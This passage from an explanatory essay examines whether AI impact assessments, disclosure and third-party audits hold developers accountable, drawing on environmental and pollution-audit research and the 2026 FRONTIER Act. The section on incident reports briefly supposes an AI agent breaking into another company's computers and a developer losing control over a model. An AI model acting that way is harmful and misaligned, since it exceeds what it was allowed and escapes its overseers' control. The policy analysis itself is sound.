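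Selbst still defends assessments, mainly as a source of information for later policy. To change a design early, staff must think seriously about harm and then persuade someone to pay for the change, which Selbst expects to be difficult at first. Leaving a useful record takes less cooperation. If 100 lenders filed assessments and 70 of them sent boilerplate, a regulator might still learn from the other 30 which targets lenders commonly try and which tests they skip, which could be enough to write a specific rule. The regulator could not treat those 30 as typical, because they would probably be more careful than average, and it would learn nothing if lenders kept the records to themselves.

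Selbst also expects resistance to weaken as documentation becomes a normal part of technical work. Regulators can help by learning how developers work and asking for information when a team already pauses to review its progress.

### What practitioners leave out

Interviews with practitioners suggest that much of the missing information has more ordinary causes than fear of legal trouble. The 14 practitioners who tried answering datasheet questions at a large technology company did not connect the questions with responsible AI. They also had trouble supplying what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know, which is easy to overlook when you use a dataset every day.

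Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. Many thought that someone earlier or later in the supply chain should deal with questions of harm, so each engineer could fill in a form honestly and still leave those questions blank.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded progress they could measure, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations separated the ethics employees from colleagues who knew how a product worked, and raising a concern could put their careers at risk. The vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' more recent study also worried about competitors.

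These studies don't estimate how common each reason is, and people who have hidden a fault are unlikely to admit it to an interviewer. The studies do suggest that penalties for false statements will not be enough. Penalties may deter a company from concealing a fault it knows about, but engineers can't report a fault that nobody has looked for.

### Seeing a system without controlling it

Even full disclosure may not hold a company to account. In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question the assumption that seeing inside a system enables people to understand and control it. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which concern power. If an organisation is beyond shame or punishment, exposing its conduct may only make the public more cynical. A company can also release so much material that readers can't find the important part, and engineers may change the system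 after readers have seen it.

Ananny and Crawford want investigators to examine the people and institutions connected to a model as well as the model itself. A rejected job applicant who had the full source code of a hiring tool would still have no way to make the recruiter reconsider. Visibility alone is therefore not enough, though this is no reason to keep the code secret.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make a broader case against compulsory disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They think legislators favour disclosure because it looks like action and costs the government little. But it works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people notice, read, understand and use it. Each new notice also competes with all the others for attention. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen,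 2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement.

Small losses at each step add up quickly. If 20% of job applicants open a notice about a hiring tool, 30% of those understand it, and 30% of those can do anything about it, the notice helps fewer than 2% of applicants:

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018

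Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly discuss disclosures to ordinary people facing unfamiliar decisions. Their criticism applies well to notices for job applicants, but less well to a system card, which can be useful even if very few people read it, as long as one of them is a regulator or a journalist.

### When disclosure changed conduct

Disclosure has sometimes worked even when customers could not switch suppliers. In 1998 US regulators began requiring larger water utilities to mail their customers an annual report on water quality. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement reduced total violations of drinking-water standards at the larger utilities by 30 to 44%, and more serious health violations by 40 to 57%. Most households can't choose another water supplier,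 but they can complain to theirs, and officials may have wanted to avoid mailing out bad news.

An example closer to AI comes from two audits of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' products and named the companies in its published results. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added two more companies. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women, for whom the products usually did worst.

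| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit had all improved and now did better than the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. Without earlier figures for the newcomers, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to publicity, but it is hard to believe it had no effect. The first audit had several advantages over most model cards: outsiders chose the test and reported separate results for each group, the companies knew how to fix the fault, and the researchers came back to check.

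Apparent successes of disclosure also need checking. In a widely cited study, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined this result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They attributed the fall to the end of a large salmonella outbreak in southern California and found no clear effect of the grades.

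Fixing a measured error also doesn't address other objections. More accurate facial recognition doesn't help someone who doesn't want the police to track them at a protest. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) calls this the specification dilemma: a system can cause harm when it fails to work as its designers specified, but also when it works exactly as they intended.

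### Do environmental statements change projects?

Impact assessment of algorithms is too new for anyone to have studied its long-run effects, but researchers have studied environmental impact statements for decades. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor examined the US Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. The agencies hired environmental specialists to write the statements, and these specialists then argued for changes from within. Project managers listened partly because outside groups could sue over a weak statement. The specialists' work also gave those groups information about the projects that they would otherwise have lacked.

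*Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, 1987) compared 239 predictions from 29 environmental impact statements with what happened after the agencies went ahead. Fewer than a third were clearly accurate, but few were clearly wrong, because many were too vague to test. This weakens Selbst's hope that partial records will help later policymakers, because a regulator can learn from a specific prediction that turns out to be wrong but not from one that fits almost any result.

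In 1997 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the environmental assessment process, reviewed the first 25 years of that process. It found that the process made agencies consider the environment and involve the public, but that agencies often began the analysis too late to influence the main decision. Jay, Jones and colleagues (2007) reached a similar view in *Environmental impact assessment: Retrospect and prospect*, a review of international research. They found that assessments often led to modest design changes but seldom stopped a project.

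Modest changes may still be worthwhile, since moving a road away from a wetland can save the wetland. Researchers may also undercount these changes, because a developer who expects an assessment may drop the worst plan before writing anything down. But Taylor's study suggests the law on algorithms will leave out much of what made the statement influential if it copies the statement without the outsiders' right to sue.

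### What a document needs around it

Data & Society's researchers compared impact assessments in fields from the environment to human rights and privacy, and identified ten components that all of them share. They don't recommend a single arrangement for every algorithm.

The list is useful for examining the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that would introduce outside assessment for developers of the most powerful AI models. The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their duties increase with their size.

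| Component | What someone has to decide | Answer in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | What gives the process authority? | Federal law, with detailed rules from a new official in the Commerce Department |
| Actors and forum | Who answers to whom? | Developers answer to the Commerce Department and to attorneys general |
| Catalysing event | What starts an assessment? | Mainly a developer's size; new models and incidents start other duties |
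| Time frame | When does it happen, and how often? | A yearly audit; for the largest developers, a further report at least every six months |
| Public access | What can outsiders read? | Summaries and redacted reports |
| Public consultation | When do other people have a say? | When officials write the rules, but not during a particular assessment |
| Method | How do assessors reach a view? | Assessors of the largest developers propose their own methods for official approval |
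| Assessors | Who does the work? | An outside organisation that the developer hires |
| Impacts | Which effects count? | Risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage |
| Harms and redress | What can injured people do? | Use other laws against the developer; sue a licensed assessor only for wilful misconduct |

The second row matters most for accountability, because a body that can only receive reports can't make anyone change a system. The row on impacts shows how narrow the bill is. It wouldn't cover a hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of people, or a hospital model that passes over sick patients.

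### Records, testers, incident reports and a power to stop

Recent proposals would add four things to published documents, each making up for a different weakness. The hospital model that predicted cost instead of medical need is a good test of what these additions could do.

Records that the developers kept as they worked could have explained why they chose cost. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers and their assessors keep each assessment report and its supporting material for at least five years. Most of this material would be evidence about the review. If a developer never recorded its reasons for a design decision, keeping the assessor's files longer would not supply them.

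It took outside testers with access to the scores and medical records to find the racial gap. The bill would let assessors of the largest developers see unredacted records and talk to staff, and it would cover models that companies use only internally. Assessors would have to state any important limits on their access and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The New York employers who withheld audits they had paid for could not have done so under this arrangement.

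The yearly audit is less demanding because the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with its own safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass, as long as the framework met the government's minimum requirements. Even good access doesn't guarantee a good test. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) notes that it remains very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know.

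Incident reports cover what happens after testing. They would have done little in the hospital case, because a patient the model passed over had no way of knowing it. They are more useful for events that someone notices, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers. The bill would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. Unlike California's law, the bill would count loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. The public could file reports too, but the official's yearly report to Congress would contain only anonymised, combined information.

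A power to stop or restrict a system would help when a fault is known but no one has corrected it. The hospital model's manufacturer cooperated when it saw the researchers' results, but the researchers could not have forced it to. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", at first for up to 45 days. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a final order would last 90 days and that the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day.

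If an assessor found a serious fault below that threshold, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommended corrections. The bill does not itself require the developer to make them, which leaves a large gap, though later regulations could require it. Amsterdam's alderman, by contrast, was able to stop Smart Check without a finding of imminent catastrophe.

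Other proposals treat this power differently. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill that would put federal testing in the Department of Energy. Developers could not release a covered model without taking part, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a framework that also required federal testing before release but did not let the testers block a model. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release it. The institute pointed out that such a requirement would have force only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up.

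### The laws and bills of 2026

States have moved faster than Congress. Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of the most advanced models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026). California and Virginia have taken first steps toward regulating auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. One new California law sets up working groups to write standards for assessors, and another creates a register and bars unregistered people or firms from selling AI audits. Virginia has told a state commission to recommend a licensing system. Mintz reports that a June executive order created a voluntary federal framework for reviewing models before release.

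The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no progress since the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that the company had never backed a federal requirement for outside assessment before.

The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks from these models. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The sponsors present this as a benefit, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says developers would get a single, clear national standard. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Cause instead asked the Senate for a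 federal minimum that states could exceed, in a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). It also asked for safety standards set by the government, because it does not trust AI companies to write their own.

A single national standard is easier to accept if officials can correct it. Under the bill, officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models, and states could not cover them with their own audit rules.

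### Who pays the assessor?

The public cost looks small beside what the largest developers spend. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, which describes an earlier and broader proposal, authorises $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the federal AI centre. The money would fund several tasks, including licensing assessors, and the centre could also charge fees to assessors and large developers. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. The centre's $100 million would be about 3% of the annual spending of a single developer at that threshold. Developers would pay for the assessments.

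That last arrangement is the main danger. Selbst warned in 2021 that professional assessors would depend on the industry for income and would want a reputation for being easy to work with. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading AI developers, so an assessor that worked for all of them might lose a fifth of its business if one left, and an assessor with a single client could lose all of it.

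The FRONTIER Act would partly guard against this. For the yearly audit, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. Licensed assessors would have to disclose their funding, and Congress's spending watchdog would report every year on whether they were independent of the industry. But a developer that disliked a report could still choose someone else for the next one. The bill also gives licensed assessors broad immunity if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. This may be needed to persuade anyone to take the job, but it removes one reason to be careful.

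The Transparency Coalition compares assessors to accounting firms, whose reputations depend on honest work. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the threat of collapse did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving them.

Better evidence comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state regulator. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Under the normal system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher.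 Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Two of the proposals for AI would also weaken the link between assessor and client. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are so few developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private market. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims now depend entirely on tests that companies produce or on assessors they select. It proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding.

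Either arrangement could copy Gujarat's payment method, but its repeat measurements would be harder to copy. An inspector can return to a chimney, measure the same pollutant and compare the result with a legal limit. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors instead judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, and two honest assessors could disagree about that without either making a mistake.
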